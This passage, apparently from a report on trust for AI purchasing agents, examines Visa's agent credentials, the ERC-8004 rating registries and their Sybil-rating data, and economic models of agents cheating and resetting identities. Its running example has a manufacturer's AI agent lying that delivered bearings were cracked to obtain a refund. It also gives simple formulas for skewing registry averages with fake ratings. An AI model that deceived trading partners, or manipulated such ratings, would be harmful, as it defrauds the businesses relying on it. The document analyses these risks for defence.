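A payment network can judge an agent's conduct much better than any one merchant can, because it sees the agent's orders at many merchants. Suppose an agent places five orders at each of 20 shops and asks for one refund at 15 of them, and that honest buyers ask for refunds on 3% of orders. A shop that sees one refund in five orders has little reason to worry, since an honest buyer would ask for at least one about 14% of the time. But the chance that an honest buyer would ask for 15 or more refunds in 100 orders is less than one in a million, so the network could easily spot the agent.

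Visa already looks for such patterns in card payments. Its system uses more than 500 attributes to score the risk of each transaction, according to VentureBeat, and Visa's customers, largely banks, can then refuse the risky ones. If Visa included an agent's history in the score, the shop would mostly learn about that history through a refused payment, and wouldn't know whether the cause was the agent, the card or a spending limit.

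Approval itself gives the shop a summary of some kind. If Visa removed every agent whose orders led to disputes more than 5% of the time, the shop could infer from a valid signature that the agent's dispute rate was probably no higher than 5%. That would be useful for a $40 order but less so for an $18,000 one, because the shop couldn't tell an agent with a 0.1% dispute rate from one with a 4.9% rate. Without a published standard for removal, the shop doesn't know whether the limit is 5% or 20%, or whether there is one.

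The network also sees only part of what happened. If the manufacturer had paid for the bearings by card, the network would have recorded a $6,000 refund, or a dispute if the manufacturer had asked its bank to reverse the payment. Neither record would show whether the bearings were cracked. The first supplier and the marketplace know the most about what happened, but Visa's and Mastercard's schemes have no field where either can report it.

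Merchants could try to assemble a history themselves. A Visa-approved agent can pass on a Payment Account Reference, a code that identifies a card account without revealing its number. The code is the same at every shop, so shops that compared codes could discover that they had the same customer. The bearings would then go on the manufacturer's record without affecting everyone else who uses the same agent. But the manufacturer could avoid this by opening a new card account, and customers who agreed to share the code for a faster checkout might object to shops using it to build a blacklist.

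### Whom the credentials protect

In its launch announcement, Visa promises to help merchants tell customers' agents from malicious bots. Verifiable Intent aims to protect cardholders from an agent that overspends, merchants from cardholders who deny having authorised a purchase, banks from misuse of their credentials, and networks and AI companies from unclear liability. Ant offers its payment partners a money-back guarantee if a criminal takes over a user's account.

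Most of these protections assume that the cardholder is honest and that the danger comes from the agent or a thief. Visa's *AI agents and security*, which discusses purchasing by businesses, calls for the agent's behaviour to match the buyer's intent exactly. In the bearings fraud it did, because the manufacturer wanted the agent to lie about the cracks. Visa's signature would have been valid, the token would have worked, and the signed instructions for buying the bearings would not have had to include the plan to claim a refund.

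The valve supplier could protect itself from an unpaid invoice by taking a card payment before it ships. Like the first supplier, it would then have the money, but the buyer might report that a third of the valves had arrived cracked.

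## Public feedback registries: how ERC-8004 works and what it has recorded

ERC-8004 is a set of public registries on a blockchain, where almost anyone can rate an agent and anyone can read the ratings. Unlike the card networks' schemes, it would give the first supplier a place to report the bearings. An ERC is a proposed standard for software that runs on Ethereum, one of the largest public blockchains. ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and reached two other blockchains within a week. Marco De Rossi, head of AI at the crypto-wallet developer MetaMask, co-wrote the standard, according to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*.

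The Identity Registry gives each agent a number, the Reputation Registry stores ratings, and the Validation Registry is for the results of independent checks. Each registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Every blockchain that adopts the standard has its own copy of the registries.

### From registration to a rating

Suppose an engineering firm runs an agent that checks technical drawings for errors and charges 50 cents a drawing. The pump manufacturer's agent wants to use it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how the live contracts work, and in this case the process would go as follows:

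1. The firm registers its agent on Base, a blockchain with lower fees than Ethereum. The Identity Registry creates a token with the next free number, say 61204. The agent's full identifier combines this number with the blockchain's ID and the registry's address, so no other agent anywhere has the same one. Whoever owns the token controls the entry.
2. The firm adds a link to a registration file, which it might keep on its own website. The file contains the agent's name, a description, the web addresses of its services and any identities it claims on other blockchains. The registry doesn't check whether any of this is true.
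3. The manufacturer's agent finds the file and sends a drawing to the address in it. The service replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and a price. The manufacturer's agent sends the request again with a signed permission to take 50 cents in USDC, a digital coin that is meant to be worth one dollar. A third party, called a facilitator, checks the permission and makes the payment on the blockchain. This way of paying is an open protocol called x402.
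4. The manufacturer's agent rates the drawing checker. It submits the number 92 and the tag "quality", and pays a small fee to the blockchain. It can also link to a feedback file with more detail, such as the task and proof of the x402 payment.
5. Another company that is thinking of using the drawing checker asks the Reputation Registry for an average of its ratings.

For each rating, the contract stores only the number, up to two tags and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it. It publishes a link to the feedback file and a hash of the file in the blockchain's log, which people can read but other smart contracts can't. The hash lets readers detect changes to the file, but if the file goes offline, the rating remains without its supporting evidence.

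Ratings can also rest on little evidence. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing ERC-8004 records, shows that one agent on Base received a rating of 95 in June. The rating is tagged "successRate", but according to the feedback file, the reviewer had only read the agent's description and registration and confirmed that the agent responded. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows another rating from the same day, which gives an agent 88 for "sybil-resistance" and has no feedback file.

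### Who may rate, and whose ratings count

The contract prevents an agent's owner, and anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent, from rating it. Anyone else can rate the agent, whether or not they have dealt with it. A reviewer can withdraw a rating, but the registry marks it as withdrawn rather than deleting it. Anyone, including the agent's owner, can respond to a rating.

Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, an earlier draft of the standard, had two rules that the live version lacks. An agent had to sign a permission before a customer could rate it, and ratings had to be between 0 and 100. Requiring permission would have kept out strangers, but it would also have let an agent block ratings from anyone it expected to complain. For example, the manufacturer's agent probably would not have signed a permission for the supplier it had just cheated.

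ERC-8004 has no official score for an agent. A company that wants an average has to give the contract a list of reviewers, and can also choose a tag, and the contract returns the mean of the matching ratings. Suppose the drawing checker has a 92 from the pump manufacturer, a 40 from a rival drawing checker and a 100 from an account nobody recognises. A company that lists all three reviewers gets an average of 77, one that leaves out the rival gets 96, and one that lists only the manufacturer gets 92. All three averages are calculated correctly, so the result depends on how well the company chose its reviewers.

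### The Validation Registry

For higher-stakes jobs, a customer might want more than other customers' opinions. Under the draft procedure for the Validation Registry, the agent's owner names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs. The validator checks the work, perhaps by rerunning the job or examining a report from protected hardware. It then posts a result between 0 and 100 and can post a new one later.

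The agent's owner picks who does the checking, as with safety certificates. The draft leaves each validation service to decide how to reward or penalise validators.

The Validation Registry has also been slow to launch. On April 26, 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while a working group finished the part for hardware reports. Xiong and colleagues found no live version on the three blockchains they studied. On June 11, the official ERC-8004 project added contracts for another blockchain, 0G, but 0G Labs (2026) mentions only the Identity and Reputation registries. The Validation Registry is therefore probably still not in live use, which leaves ratings as the only track record ERC-8004 offers.

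### What 173,473 registrations amount to

Xiong and colleagues collected every ERC-8004 registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to May 13, 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared at least one service. These agents total roughly 12,000, and the services they declare don't necessarily work.

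On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had valid files, but the files rarely offered a service. The files of 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, contained the same description of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent".

On Ethereum, 1% of owner accounts held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent, because platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

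The researchers also looked for signs that owners were maintaining their agents, such as an update made more than a day after registration. Only 0.9% of agents had both a fairly complete file and signs of upkeep. This test may miss some good agents, since an owner whose service works well may have no reason to update its entry.

One critic in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, objects that the standard is really a registry of service addresses, not agents. The drawing checker's entry would look the same if the firm replaced the AI with an ordinary program or a person. This may not matter much to a customer who only wants to know whether the service finds errors. But it means the ratings, like the records of any persistent agent, can remain after the model they were based on has been replaced.

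### 155,300 ratings, almost none with evidence

The same study found 155,300 ratings. The three blockchains differ a great deal:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
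| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Proof of payment is optional, so an honest reviewer might leave it out. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether each reviewer on Base had ever sent anyone a USDC payment of the type that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. The rest could have used free services or paid in some other way, but they can't have made x402 payments in USDC from the accounts they used for rating.

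Averages of these ratings often mean little, even if every rating is honest, because reviewers use different scales. The standard lets developers record anything from a score out of 100 to response time or revenue. Suppose one customer gives the drawing checker 100 for quality, and a monitoring service records a 1 to mean it's reachable. The average of these two perfect marks is 50.5.

Choosing a single tag doesn't always solve this. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, presumably because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 ratings are above 100, and 730 of those record revenue.

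### How one rating can ruin an average

The live contract accepts almost any number as a rating, up to a 1 followed by 38 zeros, and negative numbers too. This makes an average of all ratings extremely easy to manipulate. Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, so they add up to nm. If an attacker adds one more rating, v, the new mean is

(nm + v) / (n + 1)

To move the mean to a target t, the attacker sets this equal to t and solves for v:

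v* = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To lower its mean to 0, the attacker would need to post one rating of 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. This is well within the limit and would cost about a quarter of a cent to post on Base. The attacker could use the same formula to raise a bad agent's mean to 100.

The obvious fix is to restrict ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The attacker would then need 171 ratings of 0, costing about 46 cents on Base, to push the same agent's mean below 90. Most agents' means are much easier to move because they have so few ratings. Xiong and colleagues looked only at tags that seem to have a scale of 0 to 100 and calculated that the median agent would need one rating of 100 to lift its mean to 90. At least 68% of agents on each blockchain would need five or fewer.

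A median would be harder to move than a mean, since one extreme rating barely affects it. But someone who can create any number of accounts could still control the median by submitting more false ratings than there are honest ones. For the agent with 1,552 ratings, that would take 1,553 false ratings and cost about $4.20 on Base.

For now, there is little to gain from such attacks. Among agents on Base with x402 payments that the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total and the mean was $16.74. The true figures could be higher, because the researchers left out payments to accounts that several agents shared. Still, $0.70 is about 259 times the cost of a false rating on Base, and a fraudster hoping to win an $18,000 order would have a far stronger reason to buy a few hundred false ratings.

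### Who wrote the ratings

Xiong and colleagues traced reviewers' funding to find Sybil identities. A new blockchain account can do little until somebody sends it some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the blockchain permanently records who sent the first payment. The researchers followed each reviewer back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led to the same account, including trails that crossed between blockchains.

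The reviewers' behaviour in the largest groups supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of the ratings were exactly 70. They posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers posted 90 ratings of three agents, almost all of them 100.

But strangers can also share a funder. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account, so two people who funded their accounts from the same exchange could look like one person. A platform that gives every new user a few cents for fees would create the same pattern. A monitoring company might also use several accounts to post accurate ratings. The study reports no false-positive rate, so the share of flagged reviewers who are innocent is unknown.

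On Base, 669 ratings cite an x402 payment that matches a transaction on the blockchain, and all but one of those payments went through the same platform's escrow account. The method flags 92.6% of the ratings with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that a claim of payment is little help in judging whether a rating is genuine. They could be right, because an operator can pay its own agent, but the platform might also have funded its customers' accounts, in which case some of the flagged reviewers were real customers.

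The method can also miss Sybil identities, since an attacker could fund each account from a different exchange. The flagging rule also ignores accounts that got their first money from a smart contract, and the researchers found a suspicious group of such accounts on Base. One operator had used a contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a rating of 100. All but one then became inactive.

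The share of reviewers flagged is therefore uncertain, but some findings don't depend much on it. The group of 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain wrote about three-quarters of all the ratings there, so an average of that blockchain's ratings mostly reflects one source, whether the accounts belong to a fraudster or an overactive testing company.

It's also unclear what the flagged reviewers wanted. On Ethereum, they seem to have promoted agents that someone might hire. Among rated agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings. When these agents also had other ratings, the flagged ones typically raised an agent's mean by about 16 points. On Base, flagged ratings went to nearly every kind of agent, including 98.5% of the rated agents that had no registration file. Those ratings could have fooled few customers, since there was nothing to hire. On BNB Smart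 Chain, flagged ratings tended to lower the mean of agents that also had other ratings.

### Other counts from 2026

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, all registered within eight hours on launch day. About ten weeks later, 2,144 of them had a link to a file, but only 72 links led to a readable file. Those 72 are less than 1% of the 10,000 agents, whereas Xiong and colleagues found a valid file for 29% of all agents on Ethereum. The gap is partly due to timing, because many of the launch-day agents were registered in bulk.

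The early ratings were also concentrated, with one account posting 645 of the 980 (66%) that these agents had received. Unlike ratings spread across a set of Sybil identities, these all came from one address, so a company could exclude them by leaving that address off its list. Liu marks such accounts for screening but doesn't treat the marks as proof of bad behaviour.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which studied Ethereum from the launch to June 9, has a more hopeful result. After adjustment, agents that were more active on the blockchain tended to have better reputations, so reputation could contain some real information. But an operator that creates false ratings can create activity too, and OB-David doesn't claim a strictly causal link between activity and reputation.

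All these datasets end by June, and the number of registrations has grown quickly since then. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 AI agents registered in blockchain-based markets by October. The newer agents might be better or worse than the ones in the studies, but more registrations don't change the contract rules that made false ratings easy to post.

### The designers' answer

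A raw average of ERC-8004 feedback was never meant to serve as a trust score. The specification warns that an average across all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, so the contract requires a list of reviewers. Other companies were expected to work out which reviewers deserve trust and to calculate better scores outside the blockchain. The earlier draft describes the protocol's contribution modestly, saying it would "make signals public and use the same schema".

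A public list of raw ratings can be useful even if most of them are worthless and their averages are easy to manipulate, because the bad ratings can be filtered out, much as a search engine finds good pages on a web full of bad ones. Anyone can also build a competing score, because no marketplace owns the data.

But this answer leaves the hardest part, judging reviewers, to others. Xiong and colleagues, who showed their findings to the Ethereum team and revised their paper in response, point out that the expected system for doing this doesn't exist yet. Some partial versions do. Quicknode says its site counts a rating towards its score only if it is between 0 and 100 and has a suitable tag. That removes revenue figures and ratings of −155,000, but a false 100 from a new account would still pass. A project called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base, which helps only the people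 who use Helixa.

### Choosing reviewers

The simplest defence is to count only reviewers one already trusts. If the valve supplier lists 30 other suppliers it knows, a fraudster's thousand accounts have no effect, because none is on the list.

The supplier will rarely find a rating from the 30 suppliers it trusts. The average reviewer on Base has rated about nine agents, so 30 suppliers rating at that rate would cover at most 280 of the roughly 51,000 agents on that blockchain. The supplier could add reviewers that its 30 contacts trust, and then reviewers that those reviewers trust, but each step makes it easier for a fraudster to get onto the list, because one careless contact could let in a thousand accounts.

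A company could also sell a list of good reviewers. The supplier would then depend on that company much as it depends on a card network's approval, but it could switch to a competitor that uses the same public ratings.

### Requiring a payment

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as an x402 payment. This would stop strangers from rating agents they have never used. It would do less to stop an operator from praising its own agent, because the operator can pay itself.

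Suppose the operator of a drawing checker that works badly sends it 50 cents from each of 100 accounts. The operator gets the $50 back, less any commission, and can use it again. If the platform takes a 5% commission, the 100 fake sales cost $2.50, and if there is no commission, they cost almost nothing. Giving more weight to larger payments therefore helps only to the extent that the operator loses money on them, as it does when it pays a commission.

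The researchers suggest counting a rating only if the reviewer had paid the agent, but this rule could also exclude honest reviewers. In the bearings fraud, the manufacturer's agent paid the supplier, so the rule would have rejected the supplier's complaint, even though the supplier had the best reason to complain. The registry could accept proof of payment in either direction, but many businesses pay by card or bank transfer, which leaves no trace on a public blockchain.

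A developer in the discussion thread *ERC-8004* raises a problem for larger companies. A regulated custodian often holds their digital money and signs payments with its own key. If the custodian also signs the rating, the agent's financial history builds up under the custodian's key, and the company may lose that history if it changes custodians. The developer suggests that the agent could issue a credential to the custodian's key, which would let the registry attribute the payment to the right agent.

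### A cap for each funder

Xiong and colleagues would also limit a single funder's influence. If all accounts that trace back to one funder counted as one reviewer, the 20 accounts on BNB Smart Chain would share one vote. The same rule would stop an owner from rating its own agent through a new account, unless the owner funded that account from elsewhere.

This would make the crudest attacks useless, but it would repeat the flagging method's errors. Customers of the same exchange would share one vote, while an attacker with accounts at six exchanges would have six. Since the average rated agent on Base has only about four ratings, six votes would often be a majority. A registry could instead cap votes by verified identity, using something like a KYA check on each reviewer. That would make attacks harder, but it would also end the open access that distinguishes ERC-8004 from a card network's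 directory.

The researchers also propose that influence should cost more when more money depends on it. A reviewer might have to deposit a stake, which it would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. This would deter false ratings if the disputes were decided well. But it might also deter the first supplier, which would have to risk its own money to warn strangers about a buyer it doesn't plan to deal with again.

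### AgentValve: limiting the loss

AgentValve, a system by Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest agents can lose to dishonest ones, however many identities the dishonest ones create. It isn't designed to work out which ratings are true.

In AgentValve, trust is an amount of money that one agent extends to another. Suppose the pump manufacturer's agent trusts a design firm's agent for $500, and the design firm's agent trusts the drawing checker for $300. The manufacturer's agent has never used the drawing checker and wants to pay it $200 for a large job.

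1. Software outside the blockchain looks for a path of trust from the manufacturer's agent to the drawing checker. It finds the one through the design firm, which can support up to $300.
2. A smart contract confirms that the path has enough trust available. It sends the $200 and reserves $200 of trust on both links, so that nobody else can rely on the same trust in the meantime.
3. If the manufacturer's agent is satisfied, the contract releases the reserved trust and adds a new direct link worth $200 from the manufacturer's agent to the drawing checker.
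4. If it complains, the $200 of trust disappears permanently from both links. If it gives no feedback before a deadline, the contract releases the trust but adds no new link.

A payment from an honest agent can reach a fraudster's agents only through a link from some honest agent to one of them. If there are two such links, worth $10 each, honest agents can have at most $20 at risk, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 agents that trust each other for millions of dollars.

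A malicious buyer could also abuse complaints by making payments through honest agents and then complaining about all of them, to destroy the trust that honest agents have in each other. Zhang and colleagues limit this in two ways. The buyer can gain trust only by paying honest sellers and leaving good feedback, and the number of links in a path is capped. With a maximum of four links, the buyer can still destroy up to $300 of trust between honest agents for every $100 it has paid to honest sellers.

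In tests of a prototype with up to 10,000 Sybil identities, losses stayed within the limit. The tests used a network built from Ethereum transactions and a local copy of the blockchain software, not a working market. Approving a typical payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is reasonable for a $200 job but not for a 50-cent drawing.

The guarantee also depends on how the network starts. AgentValve needs some agents that everyone can rely on to be honest, called TrustRoots, to extend the first trust. A new seller can join by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A fraudster that pays $50 for $50 of trust and then steals $50 gains nothing. But it could instead provide good service for a year, collect $5,000 of trust from satisfied customers and then cheat them all in one afternoon. AgentValve would limit the loss to the trust that honest agents had chosen to extend,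 but it wouldn't detect the fraud in advance.

It also would not have protected the valve supplier, whose risk comes from shipping on credit, not from making a payment. A similar network could reserve trust for unpaid invoices. The supplier might then refuse to ship $18,000 of valves to a buyer that its contacts trusted for only $2,000. But the bearings complaint would reduce trust only on the links behind that order. If the valve supplier's path to the manufacturer's agent ran through other companies, that path would show as much trust as it did before the fraud.

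## Discarding a bad record: the economics of cheap identities

Even if every supplier could read the complaint about the bearings, the manufacturer could escape it by registering its agent under a new name. Researchers call this whitewashing, or an identity reset.

In the original example, honesty was more profitable because a $6,000 fraud put $20,000 of later business at risk. If new names are free, the manufacturer risks only the business that suppliers withhold from an agent with no history. If a new agent misses out on three deals worth $1,000 each before suppliers trust it, the fraud costs the manufacturer $3,000 and is profitable. To deter it, suppliers would have to withhold more than six such deals from every new agent, because they can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name.

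### Why honest newcomers pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) develops this argument for the early internet. In one example, an online support group for parents of premature babies discovered that a member had been deceiving the group for months. The members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

In their model, players meet in random pairs, and each can deal honestly or cheat. If both are honest, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains. Anyone can look up the past actions recorded under a name, but anyone can also get a new name for free.

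If names were permanent, players could punish whoever cheated in the previous round, and almost everyone would be honest. When players can get new names for free, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning as a newcomer. The whole community could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious player or one accident would end cooperation for everyone.

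A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by dealing honestly with established players, who sometimes cheat them without losing their own good standing. The dues have to be just large enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting over under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave and are replaced each round, established players would have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. Real markets have milder versions. Some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before they shipped, and traders of cards for the game Magic expected the person without a reputation to send first.

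Dues are wasteful, because the newcomer loses more than the established player gains. But Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people make occasional mistakes. Compared with full cooperation, the average player loses a share of

α / (2 − α)

where α is the fraction of players who leave and are replaced each round. The loss is about 0.5% if α is 1%, 5% if α is 10%, and 14% if α is 25%.

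Turnover could be much higher among AI agents. If every session counted as a new agent, nearly everyone would be a newcomer nearly all the time, and the proof only covers values of α below 30%. This is another reason to attach records to a persistent agent or its operator. New names are also no more expensive than they were in 2001, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) notes that they are essentially free wherever an identity is just a public key.

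### Erasing one complaint at a time

An operator may not need a new name if it can get rid of individual complaints, for example by paying reviewers to delete them. Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies a market in which players can erase any single entry from their record, whereas Friedman and Resnick's players must keep or discard their whole record. Players who expect to stay in Pei's market for a very long time almost never cooperate. They can erase whatever they just did and keep their present standing, so their prospects never get worse. They gain from cooperating only while it can still improve those prospects, so a player with the best possible reputation has no reason to cooperate.

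Erasable records also put newcomers at a disadvantage. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a market where some firms are always honest and others cheat when it suits them and easily erase the evidence. Customers see only good entries, so they judge a firm by how many it has. A short record could belong to a new honest firm or to an old dishonest one that has erased a lot. The longer honest firms usually stay in business, the less a short record is worth as evidence of honesty.

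An agent that chooses which signed references to present can also hide a bad record by leaving out the unfavorable ones. A registry that the agent can't edit, such as ERC-8004's, is better in this respect.

### Entry fees and names that can't be replaced

One of Friedman and Resnick's remedies is an entry fee for each new name. The market could share the fees among all participants, so that an honest player who needs only one name gets the money back on average. But players who leave early would get back less than they paid, and others might stay only to collect the payouts.

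Entry fees that the organiser keeps exclude people who can't afford them. Suppose players typically stay for ten rounds, so that honest trade is worth 10 in total, and that a rich player minds losing money only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The poor player won't pay more than 10 to join, but the fee would have to be over 110 to stop the rich player from cheating and coming back. No single fee can deter the rich player without excluding the poor one.

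Friedman and Resnick prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one of these permanent names per "arena", which could be one auction site or several. People can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, so honest people have a reason to choose a permanent one. Others can then trust a newcomer with a permanent name immediately, because a cheat can't get a second one in the same arena.

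The permanent name can still be a pseudonym. The cryptography works like an envelope with carbon paper inside:

1. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has no permanent name in the arena yet. It then signs the envelope without opening it.
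3. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The applicant opens the envelope and now has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

The intermediary might still guess who owns a pseudonym that appears just after someone applied, so applicants should wait a random time before using a new pseudonym. Someone could also cheat by applying in other people's names.

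How far a record follows its owner depends on the size of the arena. If each marketplace is its own arena, the manufacturer gets a new name on the second marketplace and leaves the bearings dispute behind. Treating all marketplaces as one arena would carry the dispute over, along with the record of everything else the manufacturer has bought.

A company can have good reasons to run a thousand AI agents, so it would make sense to issue one permanent name to each principal and link its agents to that name. But a company can also set up subsidiaries, and each could apply for its own permanent name.

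### What a reset costs

Without permanent names, the market has to make a reset cost more than the fraud earns. Suppose an agent earns $100 a month. If it cheats and starts again, it loses six months' income while it rebuilds its reputation, and it pays $50 to set up the new identity. Leaving out the fact that money next year is worth less than money now, the reset costs

6 × $100 + $50 = $650

An agent that loses $650 by cheating would profit from a $1,000 fraud but not from a $500 one. If it also has to deposit a $400 stake, which it forfeits if it cheats, its loss rises to $1,050 and the $1,000 fraud no longer pays.

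This assumes that someone always notices the fraud and can prove it. If the chance of that is only 50%, and an agent that gets away with the fraud keeps its reputation, the expected loss falls to $525. The stake would then have to exceed $1,350 to deter the $1,000 fraud.

Most of the $650 is lost income, so an agent that earns little has little to lose. The median ERC-8004 agent on Base has a traceable income of $0.70, so reputation hardly deters it.

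### A model of when agents cheat

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) generalizes this comparison. In its model, an agent's reputation has a level, F, which is how good its ratings are, and a maturity, M, which is how much evidence supports them. Together these determine v(F, M), the volume of business customers entrust to the agent. An agent gets little business if it has a perfect score from only two customers or a long record of bad ratings.

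In each period, the agent either works honestly for a fee or cheats and keeps a share of the money customers have entrusted to it. If it cheats, it forfeits its stake, pays the cost of a restart and continues with a worse reputation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the numerical runs |
|---|---|---|
| F | Reputation level | From 0 to 1 |
| M | Maturity of the record | From 0 to 1 |
| v(F, M) | Volume of business, written v below | √(F × M) |
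| f | Fee for honest work, as a share of volume | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of volume that the agent can steal | 0.7 |
| s | Stake, as a share of volume | Varies |
| a | Cost per period of locking up each dollar of stake | Varies |
| r | Cost of a restart | 0.05 |
| q | Quality of the honest work | The agent chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| c(q) | Cost of providing that quality | 0.125 × q² |
| β | Value today of a dollar earned next period | Varies |
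| V | Value of all future business from a given reputation | Follows from the rest |

The agent stays honest if

f × v − a × s × v − c(q) + β × V(honest) ≥ (θ − s) × v − r + β × V(restart)

The left side is this period's fee, minus the costs of the stake and of good work, plus the value of the reputation the agent will have next period. The right side is what the agent can steal, minus the stake and the restart cost, plus the value of starting again. The agent chooses q to maximize the left side. In the baseline, a new identity starts with F and M both at 0.01.

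### Why a good reputation can be a temptation

A better reputation does not necessarily make an agent more honest, because v is on both sides of the condition. A better reputation brings in more fees, which gives the agent more to lose, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money that it could steal.

Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger when reputations change very slowly. Without a stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

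θ > f / (1 − β)

and shrinks with reputation if θ is smaller than that. The right side is the value today of earning the fee on one unit of volume forever. With a fee of 0.06 and θ at 0.7, the switch comes when β is about 0.91.

Take two agents with the same excellent rating, F = 0.9. One is fairly new, with M = 0.1, and the other is well established, with M = 0.9. Their volumes are 0.3 and 0.9. If β is 0.9 and there is no stake, the condition gives these values in the slow-changing case:

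| | New agent | Established agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying honest | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| Value of cheating and restarting | 0.165 | 0.585 |

The new agent stays honest and the established one cheats. If β is 0.95 instead, both stay honest, because future fees are worth twice as much. Gatta and colleagues link β to how often customers arrive, since more frequent customers bring the next fee sooner. An operator that plans to retire its agent next month would also put a low value on future fees, so a long record is least reassuring shortly before the agent is retired.

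*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* lists this pattern, which it calls oscillation, among the standard attacks on reputation systems. Someone builds up a reputation, exploits it, and possibly does it again. A rating alone doesn't prevent this. The AgentValve paper notes that an agent that decides whether to pay directly from a seller's score could put any amount of money at risk.

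Customers can also reduce θ, the share an agent can steal. ERC-8183, a proposed standard from February 2026, holds the customer's payment in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work. If escrow cut θ from 0.7 to 0.5 in the example above, the established agent would stay honest even with β at 0.9. With escrow, a newcomer also doesn't have to wait to be trusted, though someone has to judge the work.

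### What the numerical runs found

Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model on a computer, without assuming that reputations change slowly. They measured the share of combinations in a grid of F and M values for which cheating was the better choice. Larger stakes generally reduced that share, as did a higher β. These results come from a model with assumed numbers, not from observing agents. The model leaves out random or dishonest ratings and differences between customers.

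The runs compared making a cheating agent restart under a new identity with letting it continue under the old one with a lower rating. Cheating was generally attractive in fewer cases when the agent had to restart, because restarting erases the whole record, while a bad rating only lowers the score. If the latest rating counts for a tenth of the score F, a single fraud reduces F from 0.9 to 0.81, and a well-established agent loses only about 5% of its business.

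An agent with a long record of honest deals may therefore do better to keep its old name after cheating. A registry that reports only averages makes this easier, since one fraud in 501 deals still leaves a success rate of 99.8%. To deter established agents from cheating, a registry would have to show proven fraud separately from the average or ban the identity.

### How large a stake has to be

Reputation and stakes work much better together than separately. With the baseline numbers, β at 0.9 and no cost to locking up money, a stake of about 6% of volume would keep even the busiest agent honest in the slow-changing case. If the agent cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be 59% of volume.

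*Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about games such as online poker that run jointly on the players' own computers, where a losing player can quit early. Players who quit can return under a new pseudonym, so each game is effectively a one-off, and only a large deposit keeps them from quitting.

Stakes also cost honest agents the return their money could earn elsewhere. An honest agent bears this cost in every period, while a cheat loses the stake only once. If a is greater than 1 − β, the cost adds up to more than the stake itself, and raising the stake can make cheating more tempting for a busy agent. In the slow-changing case, Gatta and colleagues show that raising the stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as honest work is still profitable after the cost of the stake. They suggest paying interest on stakes to reduce the problem.

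A larger stake can also lead to worse service. It makes honest business less profitable, so in the model the agent has less reason to spend money on quality to attract more business. Agents with a high rating also make less effort because they have less left to gain, while agents with a more mature record make more effort.

Xu proposes that agents without money could use their reputation as collateral and lose it if they default. This adds little deterrence, because an agent that cheats already risks its reputation. In the earlier example, the agent would still lose $650. The lender also wouldn't get any money back, whereas a forfeited stake could compensate the victim.

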